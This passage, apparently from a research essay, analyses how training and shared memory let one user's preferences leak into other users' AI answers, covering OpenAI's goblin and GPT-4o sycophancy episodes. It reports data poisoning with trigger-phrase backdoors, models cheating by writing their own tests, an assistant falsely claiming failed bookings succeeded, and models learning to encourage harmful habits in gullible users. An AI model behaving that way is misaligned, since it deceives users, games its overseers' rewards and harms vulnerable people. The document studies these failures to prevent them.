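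Routing alone, however, would not keep A's preferences from affecting B's answers, because it limits which weights A's data can change but not whose answers use those weights. In the earlier two-user example, A's gradient was (1, 0) and B's was (0.8, 0.6). Routing A's data to the first weight would make no difference, since A's gradient already affects only that weight, and B's score would still move 80% as far as A's. To protect B, the system has to switch off A's region whenever B asks a question. The region is then a private adapter that was trained along with the rest of the network.

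Absorption is also less desirable for users' preferences than for dangerous knowledge. It can compensate for missing labels, but few are missing here because a developer usually knows which user gave each rating. And if user A's region has absorbed a general skill at writing short answers, deleting that region could make the model worse for other users who like short answers.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) comes closer to what users would need. It uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component called a router sends each word to a few of many subnetworks, or experts. Hazardous data updates only certain experts, and the router can't select those experts while the model trains on general data. Most of the other shared weights are frozen. But the router learns from both kinds of data, so if a developer gave each user some experts in this way, one user's feedback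 could still change which of the remaining experts the router selected for another user.

Gradient routing can also take more computing power to reach the same loss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) compared ways of keeping biology out of models trained on Wikipedia. The original gradient routing method ended training with about the same loss that a model trained on lightly filtered text had reached 20% of the way through. The paper's own version gave a better balance between removing biology and keeping everything else. None of these experiments tried to separate users, and a product would need a region for each user rather than for each kind of data.

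### Loading the wrong adapter

Even perfectly isolated adapters can fail to keep users' preferences separate if the system loads the wrong one. In vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, each adapter must have a unique ID number, but according to the documentation, the program doesn't enforce this. By default, it also doesn't load an adapter if one with the same number is already in memory.

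If an operator accidentally gives the adapters of two users, A and B, the same ID number, the program could by default answer B with A's adapter when A's is already in memory. Even if the operator assigned numbers at random from two billion possibilities, 100,000 users would produce two or three matching pairs on average. The same default could also leave B with an old version of his adapter if the operator retrained it and kept the number.

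There seem to be no public reports of this happening to real users. A developer posting as pokerfaceSad described a related bug in vLLM and submitted a fix in *Wrong lora mapping during prompt logprobs computing*. The program used the same assignment of adapters for two different calculations, which could make it fail or return wrong probabilities for the words in a prompt. The bug doesn't directly change the text a user receives, but it could spoil a swap test that relies on those probabilities.

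A mix-up amounts to an accidental swap test whose result nobody measures. B would probably notice an answer in the wrong language but might not notice one that was a little too short.

Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, built a service that checks whether it has loaded the approved adapter and whether that adapter is affecting the output. The service runs in a protected area of the processor that the cloud operator can't read. In 400 test dialogues, its answers were identical to those of the same model run directly in the protected area, and it took about 1% longer. But the service has only one adapter. A server with many owners' adapters also has to match each request to the right one. For instance, it could store the owner's account number with each adapter and refuse to generate text unless that number matches the account that sent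 the request.

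## ChatGPT's Nerdy personality, whose habits reached other users

ChatGPT used to let users choose a personality called Nerdy. After OpenAI trained its model to play this character, the model began to mention goblins to people who had never chosen Nerdy. OpenAI described this in *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026.

Choosing Nerdy added a system prompt that described the model as "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and told it to undercut pretension with playful language. OpenAI also used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to write answers that score highly. In scoring the Nerdy style, OpenAI unintentionally favoured metaphors about creatures.

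OpenAI first saw the pattern in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the increases especially alarming.

GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes one answer that called ovens "filthy little goblins". This time OpenAI looked at where the mentions occurred and found them concentrated among users of the Nerdy personality. It then had Codex, its coding agent, compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward favoured the creature answers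 in 76.2% of the datasets, compared with about half if mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward.

OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had, although OpenAI never offered Nerdy with it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* quotes a user who found that the model kept calling software bugs gremlins and goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction appeared twice, according to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who like the goblins.

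### Concentration and spread

The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in all other responses ((66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5)).

A third of the mentions were outside Nerdy, but these didn't necessarily come from Nerdy's training. Some were presumably in answers about folklore or fantasy games. Nerdy users may also ask about these subjects more often than other users, which would inflate the ratio of 78.

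OpenAI's better evidence comes from tracking the model during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, as one would expect if training had changed something the model uses under any prompt. A language model gives each possible next word a score s and makes the word's probability proportional to exp(s), so adding d to a rare word's score multiplies its probability by about exp(d). For example, using invented rates that match the ratio of 78, a d of 1.01 raises a word's chance from 78 to about 214 in 10,000 with the Nerdy prompt, and from 1 to 2.75 in 10,000 without it. The scores with and without the prompt seem to have moved almost equally far, whereas B's score moved 80% as far as A's in the earlier two-user example.

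### Two ways out of the personality

OpenAI offers two explanations for the spread. One is that when a developer uses reinforcement learning to reward a habit in one condition, the habit can spread to others, because the same weights produce all the answers. The parallel rise supports this, but anything else in training that favoured goblins would also have raised both rates. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had repeated the training without the Nerdy reward.

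Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested a version of this in small open models (*The Persona Hierarchy Model*, 2026). They trained the models on answers that mentioned goblins, with the same system prompt before every example, then measured how often goblins came up under that prompt and under others. The table shows average results for three training prompts.

| Training on goblin answers | Mentions under the training prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
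|---|---|---|
| With the training prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then with the training prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

(In the middle row, the first figure is for the three prompts used in the other rows.)

If the model had no earlier training on the habit, it mentioned goblins almost only under the prompt used in training. Training with just the first line of the real Nerdy prompt gave a similar result, and the rate of goblin mentions was 61.9 percentage points higher under that line than elsewhere. But when the model had already learned to mention goblins without a system prompt, further training under a specific prompt raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%.

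This suggests ChatGPT may have had a mild goblin habit before the Nerdy reward strengthened it. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1, and Gizmodo reports that some users had noticed it for at least a year. Also, a reward can only reinforce words the model already writes occasionally. However, Zhao and colleagues trained their models to imitate goblin answers, whereas OpenAI rewarded answers the model had written itself, so the two cases are only loosely comparable.

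Zhao and colleagues explain their results with a default persona, the character a model adopts when no prompt asks for another. They propose that training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona changes the model's behaviour everywhere, while training under a more distant prompt has a narrower effect. To measure distance, they averaged the model's internal state over 10,000 web texts for each prompt and compared the averages. Across 120 trained models and four behaviours, behaviour tended to spread less when the training prompt was farther from the default, with average correlations of 0.72 for a Qwen model and 0.59 for a Llama model.

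Training a model to answer the same way under the Nerdy line as it did by default made the effects of later training under that line spread more widely. But the change was modest for goblins. The gap between the training prompt and the others shrank from 61.9 points to 51.3, while for sycophancy it fell from 26.0 to 5.6. Distance from the default therefore can't be the whole explanation.

OpenAI's other explanation is that it reused the model's own answers as training data. The reward makes playful answers more common, and some of them mention goblins. OpenAI then trains the next model on a selection of the model's answers, so the next model learns to mention goblins too. This could spread a habit even if the Nerdy personality had its own private adapter, because answers written with that adapter could still be used to train the next model.

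The concentration figures show how large the effect could be. Suppose OpenAI had reused a random sample of ChatGPT's responses and removed the system prompts. The sample would contain

0.975 × 1 + 0.025 × 78 = 2.93

times as many goblins per response as ordinary users had been getting. A model that imitated the sample would almost triple the rate for those users, even though only one response in 40 came from Nerdy. If the examples kept their system prompts, the model could learn to associate the goblins with Nerdy, and the effect on everyone else would be smaller.

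The direct evidence for this explanation comes from OpenAI's search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, the example answers that the model was trained to imitate. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin", and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further verbal tics. It did not publish how many examples there were, what share came from Nerdy, or whether the examples still included their prompts. It also did not report training a comparison model without these examples.

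GPT-5.5's behavior doesn't show which explanation matters more. The reused examples could have caused its mentions of goblins, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it also trained the model with the Nerdy reward before removing that reward. Both explanations are plausible, and the two causes could easily have worked together.

### Whose preference spread

OpenAI wrote the Nerdy reward to encourage a style that users had chosen, and did not learn it from any one user. Mother Jones describes the training as using rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI mentions only a signal designed to encourage the personality. The users who chose Nerdy wanted playful explanations, and there is no sign that they asked for goblins. Strictly speaking, this is not cross-user contamination, because the habit that spread was not a user's preference.

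The case is still good evidence about what happens after training begins. Training for one group of users seems to have changed the answers that other users received, and some of those users complained. Neither of OpenAI's explanations depends on who wrote the reward. If the company had learned the reward from the ratings of Nerdy users who loved goblins, training would have changed the same weights, and the same answers would have been available for reuse.

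This case is much weaker evidence about how far one person's preferences would spread, because a company can apply its reward to many datasets over a whole training run. The effect also wasn't bad for everyone, since some users enjoyed the goblins.

### Examples from outside the condition

Training only on Nerdy answers gives the model no examples of how to answer users who haven't chosen that personality. A developer can supply those examples by also training on prompts that don't ask for the personality, paired with ordinary answers that don't mention creatures.

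Zhao and colleagues tested this in a case where the habit spread widely. They trained a Qwen model to mention goblins under the common prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The model then mentioned them in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. In another run, they added to the training data answers that the original model had written without a system prompt. This cut the rate under other prompts to 4.0%, while the rate under the training prompt was 62.7%. In a Llama model, the same change cut the rate under other prompts from 50.5% to 5.4%.

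They also tried a direct penalty on changes to the model's default behaviour:

loss = task loss + KL(original model's answers ‖ new model's answers)

The task loss uses the training prompt, while the KL term compares the two models' answers with no system prompt. On the Qwen model, this cut the spread to 4.5%. Both methods preserve the original model's behavior, so they would work poorly for a model that already mentioned goblins by default. If ChatGPT had the habit before the Nerdy training, it would have had to be removed from ChatGPT's ordinary answers before using either method.

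A similar penalty worked well in reinforcement learning, but on a behaviour that nobody wanted. Zhao and colleagues gave a Qwen model programming problems that it could appear to solve by writing its own test. The penalty reduced cheating from 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt, to at most 0.2%, and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. However, cheating also disappeared under the prompt used in training. A similar result for Nerdy could take the playful style away from the users who had chosen it, so the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning can teach a style to one group and keep it from the rest.

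### Asking for the habit during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted habit, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the model then shows the habit much less than it would after ordinary training. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues proposed the technique for training with imperfect rewards at about the same time, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*.

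Tan, Woodruff and colleagues suggest that it works because the instruction makes the habit less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. The slope of the loss with respect to a word's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave the word. If the model gives "goblin" a 1% chance where a training example uses it, the slope is −0.99. If an instruction to mention goblins has already raised that chance to 90%, the slope is only −0.1, so the example changes the score by about a tenth as much.

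In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals. Another experiment, closer to the problem of serving many users, used Spanish answers for half of the training examples and French for the other half, and included the instruction only with the Spanish ones. When tested without the instruction, the model reliably answered in French. A developer could similarly label one group's answers with that group's preference and leave everyone else's unlabelled.

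For inoculation to work, the instruction has to describe the habit. When the researchers trained on insecure code, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code reduced emergent misalignment, but a nearly identical prompt without the errors did not. In the Nerdy prompt, OpenAI asked for playfulness and never mentioned creatures, so by this account the prompt would have done little to inoculate the model against mentioning goblins. OpenAI would have had to notice the habit before it could describe it in a prompt.

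Tan, Woodruff and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, but the Nerdy reward was used in reinforcement learning. When Zhao and colleagues tried inoculation in their reinforcement learning experiment, the model still cheated in 23% to 45% of answers, with large differences between training runs, and lost most of the gain in accuracy.

Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, combined inoculation with training examples that lacked the inoculation prompt. They studied data in which a wanted trait and an unwanted one usually appeared together, such as answering in French and writing in capitals. They set aside 5% of the examples as a clean set that showed only the wanted trait, and repeated these until they made up 25% of training. The clean examples had varied ordinary prompts, and the rest had the inoculation prompt. In all six setups, the unwanted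 trait appeared less often under ordinary prompts than it did with plain inoculation. The variety of prompts mattered. When all the clean examples shared one standard prompt, unwanted traits still appeared less often on average, but a habit of answering in verse appeared more often than with plain inoculation.

Inoculation doesn't erase a habit. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), typing the English label for a bad trait brought it back in 12% to 32% of answers after training with the combined method. Replacing the label with a learned marker that users can't type cut this to at most 8%. A personality menu could insert such a marker only when a user chose Nerdy, not when they wrote "nerdy" in a question. The separation might still be incomplete, because in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), synonyms for the marker, or an instruction saying that it didn't apply,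 often still brought out the behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts most likely to do this put the model in an internal state similar to the one in training, even if their wording was different. If the same holds for styles, a user who asks a playful question might get some of the Nerdy habits without choosing them.

An instruction against the habit, like the one in Codex, is also unreliable. In the cheating experiment, the cheating rate was still 53.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning with a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating. OpenAI didn't publish how well its goblin instruction worked.

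### Separate data and audits

A developer could stop a habit from spreading through reused answers by storing the data for each condition separately. The developer would save each answer with the system prompt and reward that produced it, and keep Nerdy answers out of the general training set. In the earlier calculation, leaving them out would prevent the near-tripling.

None of these studies tested separate stores directly, but Dymkiewicz and colleagues measured the effect of sorting errors. Putting answers with the unwanted trait into the clean set substantially increased the trait's spread, while putting clean answers among the inoculated ones made little difference. A developer should therefore keep answers of unknown origin out of the general store.

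Sorting by source doesn't require anyone to identify a habit first, as filtering by word does. A word filter can also remove too much, since OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, and it would miss a preference passed on by subliminal learning. But once a habit has spread through the weights, separate stores can't undo it, and the model's ordinary answers will mention goblins too.

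Developers therefore also need to audit each reward's effect inside and outside its scope. Zhao and colleagues' experiments provide a template, in which the developer trains under one prompt, tests under many others, and calculates

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under the other prompts

Narrowness can be misleading by itself. In the invented example, goblin mentions rose from 78 to 214 per 10,000 under the Nerdy prompt and from 1 to 2.75 elsewhere. Narrowness increased from 77 to about 211, which looks like better confinement, even though mentions nearly tripled for everyone else. An audit should also compare the rate outside the condition with its level before training and, ideally, with the rate from a training run without the reward.

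An auditor also needs something to measure. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a forum post about the case, argues that people noticed this leak only because it was a single noun that anyone could search for. The post suggests that many other leaks probably go unseen, but gives no data on how many. A reward that made everyone's answers slightly shorter would leave no odd word to search for, so an auditor would find the leak only by comparing lengths.

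## Ratings from live users that change the model for everyone

OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward itself, but in an earlier update to ChatGPT it used a reward based on users' ratings, so some of the preferences that spread came from users. It began releasing that update, a new version of GPT-4o, on 24 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

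### The update and the rollback

OpenAI trains GPT-4o with reinforcement learning that combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes meant to improve the use of memory and bring in fresher data.

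Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an OpenAI post from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer when he read it. If the answer encouraged him to quit his job, he may not find out for months whether the advice was good.

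OpenAI's pre-launch tests generally looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the users' reactions.

The A/B test was a weak check because one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, which the update had been trained to earn. Such a model should do well on that measure even if it has got worse in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live example, using models trained to earn more "Love" reactions. A moderate weight on this goal raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a heavy weight raised it by 28%, but the model trained with the heavy weight also began ending conversations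 unnecessarily.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the updated model was behaving badly. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said that problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch even when A/B results looked good, and it added tests for sycophancy. It also promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some models before launch, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The shorter post adds that OpenAI would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let users choose among several personalities, because one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. ChatGPT later offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy.

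### How much the ratings contributed

OpenAI doesn't say how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, how much weight the new reward had, how many ratings there were or who gave them. It's also unclear how new the practice was. The shorter post describes learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of training, while the longer one says the update introduced an additional reward based on them.

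Even if OpenAI had retrained the model without the ratings, the result might not have given a single answer. Suppose that the total reward originally favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.3 points, and that each of three changes moves this gap by 0.15 towards flattery. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the earlier formula for the second phase of training gives these results:

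| Changes included | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One | 18% |
| Two | 50% |
| All three | 82% |

The ratings add 13 percentage points if they are the only change and 32 if the other two changes are already in place. This would also explain how each change could pass its own test while the combination fails.

If the ratings did have a substantial effect, a user who wanted candour and had never rated anything got worse answers because of what other people had liked, which is cross-user contamination. But it may not be only that, because some people who gave flattering answers a thumbs-up may not have wanted a flattering assistant either. In that case, the reward misrepresented their preferences too.

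Users also sometimes praise a model for behavior its developer wouldn't want to reward. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied the praise and complaints that people typed during real conversations with chatbots. They found that the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an improper request. If a developer rewarded every answer that drew praise, the model could become more willing to comply with such requests from anyone.

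### Feedback from a single account

The GPT-4o update combined ratings from many people. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an MIT study, tested how much a single account could change a model. The researchers trained models with about 7 billion weights on 2,000 rated answers, 10% representing one user with an agenda and the rest from a public dataset. They generated this user's ratings themselves and did not use a live product.

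One of the user's aims was to make the model accept invented facts about an animal that doesn't exist. When Hillel and colleagues put the false answers directly into the training data, the model chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only general ability would have missed the problem.

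An ordinary user can't write the training data, so the researchers also tested a user who could only send requests and rate the model's replies. After training on these ratings, the model chose the false claim in 51% or 65% of two-option questions, depending on the version of the method, up from 5% before training. Guessing would give about 51%, so in that version the ratings had removed the model's preference for the truth without creating a clear preference for the false claim. General ability again stayed about the same.

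The effect was weaker in open-ended answers. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, the invented animals and some false financial news did not carry over into them, even when the one user supplied 40% of the data. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them from that user, 16% of the answers contained the planted claims. With a second training method, DPO, the paper reports an effect of only 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open-ended answers.

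But an insecure programming habit did carry over, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers when the user supplied 10% of 2,000 examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it a new claim. Every chatbot already produces short answers and flattery, so preferences for them may spread more like the programming habit than like the imaginary animal.

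### Share or number

In a large service, no single user supplies close to 10% of the ratings. If a million people each rated one answer, another user would have to rate about 111,000 answers to supply 10%. With 200 ratings, as in the experiment, she would supply 0.02%.

Hillel and colleagues found, however, that the number of planted examples mattered more than their share. In the experiment on false news, after training on 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up from 34% before training.

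The strongest evidence that number matters comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 documents were enough, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest, and the planted text made up 0.00016% of their training data. With 100 documents, the attack failed. When they fine-tuned existing models, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 similarly made little difference.

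These results don't show that 250 ratings could change how ChatGPT answers everyone. Souly and colleagues planted complete texts, not ratings, and their models misbehaved only after a trigger phrase that ordinary text never contained, so nothing else in the data taught the models to respond to it differently. Hillel and colleagues suggest a similar reason for their own results. They propose that ordinary feedback doesn't cancel the effect of the planted examples because the gradients of the two are almost at right angles.

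A user's influence therefore depends on their share of the ratings that bear on the same behaviour. Suppose a million other ratings of answer length are evenly split, and one user adds 200 in favour of short answers. Short answers now win 50.01% of comparisons. With β = 0.1, the assistant ends up giving them 50.1% of the time instead of 50%, a change nobody would notice. But if the same user rates 200 answers about an obscure software library that no one else has rated, she supplies all the direct evidence on that subject.

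Other people's data can strengthen a planted trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. As in the earlier experiments on subliminal learning, the lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained only on these lists never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

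The proposed explanation is that every planted example contains both the number task and Michael's name, so those examples alone don't determine which of the two goes with German. The ordinary lists contain the task without German, which makes the name the likelier cause.

Both the share and the number of planted examples mattered in these experiments. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were planted, and it was zero when all or none were. In a separate experiment, training on 600 outdated bird names and 20,000 ordinary examples made a model adopt a 19th-century persona in 77.3% of its answers to Michael. With 100 outdated names and the same total number of examples, it did so in 7.7%.

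### Separation that does harm

In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, the model used German only with Michael, which was good for the other users. But a model that learns to treat some users differently can also learn to treat them badly.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this with simulated users and open models. In one set of conversations, users asked for help with problems such as substance abuse. Most rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded the model for encouraging the habit. The model saw a short description of each user, and the descriptions of those who rewarded encouragement suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot.

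Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This earned the highest reward because each group got answers it rated highly. Williams and colleagues report that the result held even when the descriptions didn't say the users were gullible.

A pooled reward would have ignored the difference between the two groups and probably protected the 2%, because most ratings favoured sound advice. Because the model treated the groups differently, the susceptible users' own ratings led it to give them harmful answers. The model also relied on cues in the text, so a new user who sounded dependent might get similar answers without having rated anything. Private adapters would protect users from one another's preferences but would still learn from a reward that is wrong for the user, and Williams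 and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with a separate model for each user.

The behaviour was also hard to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the test scores, so the model looked safer than it was.

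Another remedy was to have a second model discard conversations in which the assistant had behaved badly, whatever rating the user had given. This often helped. In one task, however, the assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. The filter stopped the lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

### Deciding which ratings count

A simple precaution is to cap how much each user can contribute. If a user has given n ratings and the cap is c, the developer gives each rating a weight of

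min(1, c/n)

so the user's total weight never exceeds c. With a cap of 5, the single account in the MIT experiment would count for 5 ratings instead of 200, or about 0.3% of the total if the other users were all below the cap. This limits the effective number of ratings as well as their share, so it also helps on subjects that nobody else rates.

A cap on how much each user's ratings count doesn't stop someone who opens 40 accounts. It also doesn't stop a preference that many people share from changing the model, and nothing in OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update suggests that a few heavy raters caused the problem. With a cap, a conscientious user who reports 200 real errors counts no more than someone who reports five.

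Another rule is to count a rating only when people who usually disagree have rated the answer the same way. The social network X uses a rule like this for Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts. The table shows how this rule could affect two answers if one group of users supplied 80% of the ratings.

| Answer | Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Pooled approval | Lower of the two groups |
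|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 95% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Candid | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Pooled ratings favour the flattering answer, but scoring each answer by the approval of whichever group likes it less favours the candid one. The rule would also stop a single account from changing the model on an obscure subject, since no one unlike its owner would have rated the same thing. Groups want opposite things on answer length, so neither side's ratings would count and the shared default would not change. The developer could set length for each user with a code or an adapter.

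The rule has two serious weaknesses. It discards many honest ratings on rare subjects, and it fails if every group makes the same mistake. For example, if most people enjoy flattery when they first read it, unlike users will agree in rating it highly, and the rule will accept those ratings.

Waiting before using ratings helps with that kind of mistake. A developer can check whether the user came back to correct the answer or reversed the advice before deciding how much a thumbs-up should count. Waiting also leaves time to remove ratings from accounts that turn out to be fake. The developer can then release the new model to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, and stop if its behaviour gets worse. OpenAI finished rolling out the April update to every user in two days and recognised the problem two days later.

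A holdout group is a random set of users who stay on a model that was not trained on the new ratings. Without one, a company that keeps updating everybody's model has nothing to compare against, and could miss a slow drift towards flattery. The company should also compare results separately for different groups of users. If a change made harmful answers 80 percentage points more common for 2% of users and had no effect on the rest, the overall rate would rise by only 1.6 points.

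Live comparisons also have a flaw that a larger group of users won't fix. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users change what they ask in response to the model they have. A model could therefore get better ratings by steering people towards easy requests, for example by offering simple follow-up tasks, without getting better at answering a given request. Running the same fixed set of questions through both models would expose this. But users may also need time to discover what a better model can do, so a short live test can miss real improvements.

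### Training on live use in 2026

In March 2026, Meta published *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes in unusual detail how the company trained the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over 15 versions, Meta used conversations with each version as data for the next. It tested new versions on random groups of users for seven days, and seven of the eight it deployed after launch increased engagement.

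Meta relied mainly on trained annotators' choices between answers, because it found users' reactions noisy even after heavy filtering. It built models to predict several reactions, such as a thumbs-up or a Love emoji, but used only two predictions: the chance of a thumbs-up and the chance that the user would continue the conversation. It used these to select example answers for training. Nie and colleagues say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is an open research question.

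Two of Meta's precautions directly address contamination. Meta filtered the pairs of answers that its annotators compared by how much they differed in length and number of emojis, to keep the reward model from learning to favor length or emojis. It also limited each character to 3% of the conversations used for training and balanced the data by region and language. Nie and colleagues don't list a cap on individual users among the main constraints, so someone who talked to many characters could still supply a lot of data.

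These precautions don't settle whether engagement is the right goal. A seven-day test can show that people chat more with a character, but not whether they will be glad they did a year later.

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, updates its model much faster. It collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version of its Composer model, turns them into rewards, and can release a new version every five hours, or 33 versions during one of Meta's seven-day tests. Cursor described this system in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science.

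daily.dev's summary of Cursor's results says that the model's edits stayed in users's code 2.28% more often and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Whether an edit survives is probably a better signal than a thumbs-up, because the user has had time to find out if the code works. The model still found ways to exploit its rewards. It learned to produce broken commands to avoid negative rewards, and to ask unnecessary questions instead of making edits that users might reject.

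## Agents that share one memory among several users

Ratings from live users change a model only after its developer trains on them. A shared memory can affect answers sooner, because an agent can read a record of one user's request while answering the next user's. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang et al., April 2026) tests how often this leads to wrong answers when every user is honest and every stored request was reasonable for the person who made it.

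### Write, read and act

In one example, an agent answers questions about hospital records for two users who mean different things by "last year". The first user means the past 12 months, so the agent writes a short program that counts back 12 months and stores it with her question. It then reuses the program for the second user, who means the previous calendar year.

The paper adds a third step, acting, to the write and read operations described earlier. Suppose that S is the store, and that user u makes request x and gets answer y. The next user, u′, then makes request x′:

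write: S⁺ = W(S, u, x, y)

read: z = R(S⁺, u′, x′)

act: y′ = f(u′, x′, z)

Here z is what the system fetches from the store, and y′ is the second user's answer. The read step receives u′, so a system could use it to leave out records that apply only to other people. Neither agent in the study does this. The hospital agent, EHRAgent, fetches the four stored records whose wording is closest to the new question. The other agent helps people use Slack, a workplace chat service, and its input includes the full history of everyone's conversations with it.

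Yang and colleagues distinguish three types of contamination:

- **Meaning.** The agent adopts one user's reading of an ambiguous term. Besides "last year", one user counted microbiology cultures as lab tests, which changed the next user's list of the most frequent tests.
- **Data transformation.** The agent adopts a rule for processing or presenting results. One user wanted a count of hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who needed the number got "nonzero".
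- **Procedure.** The agent adopts a way of doing the task. On Slack, one user had the agent skip messages with links when it counted activity, so a later user's ranking of everyone's messages left them out too.

The researchers ran each task with and without the first user's record, using only tasks that the agent had completed correctly without it. The record led to contamination in 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III and 70.7% on eICU, two public databases of hospital records, and in 57.4% on Slack.

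Most of these errors would be hard to notice. On eICU, 98% of the failures were wrong answers that looked normal. On MIMIC-III, whose tables are more complicated, the agent returned no answer in 41% of failures, so the user could at least see that something had gone wrong.

The rates don't show how often this would happen in a real office. The researchers wrote 34 conventions by hand, choosing ones that would cause an error, and paired each with up to three similar tasks. EHRAgent's store held only five records, including the first user's, and the agent fetched four of them, so even a random choice would have included the first user's record 80% of the time. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may be better at recognising that a record doesn't apply.

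Chance may account for some of the failures too. Yang and colleagues report no error rate from repeated runs with a clean store, and a task the agent usually gets right can pass the initial check and fail later. They also didn't test a harmless fifth record. On EHRAgent, the first user's record pushes one of the original examples out of the agent's input, which could change the answer even if the record contained no unusual convention.

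### Cleaning records before storage

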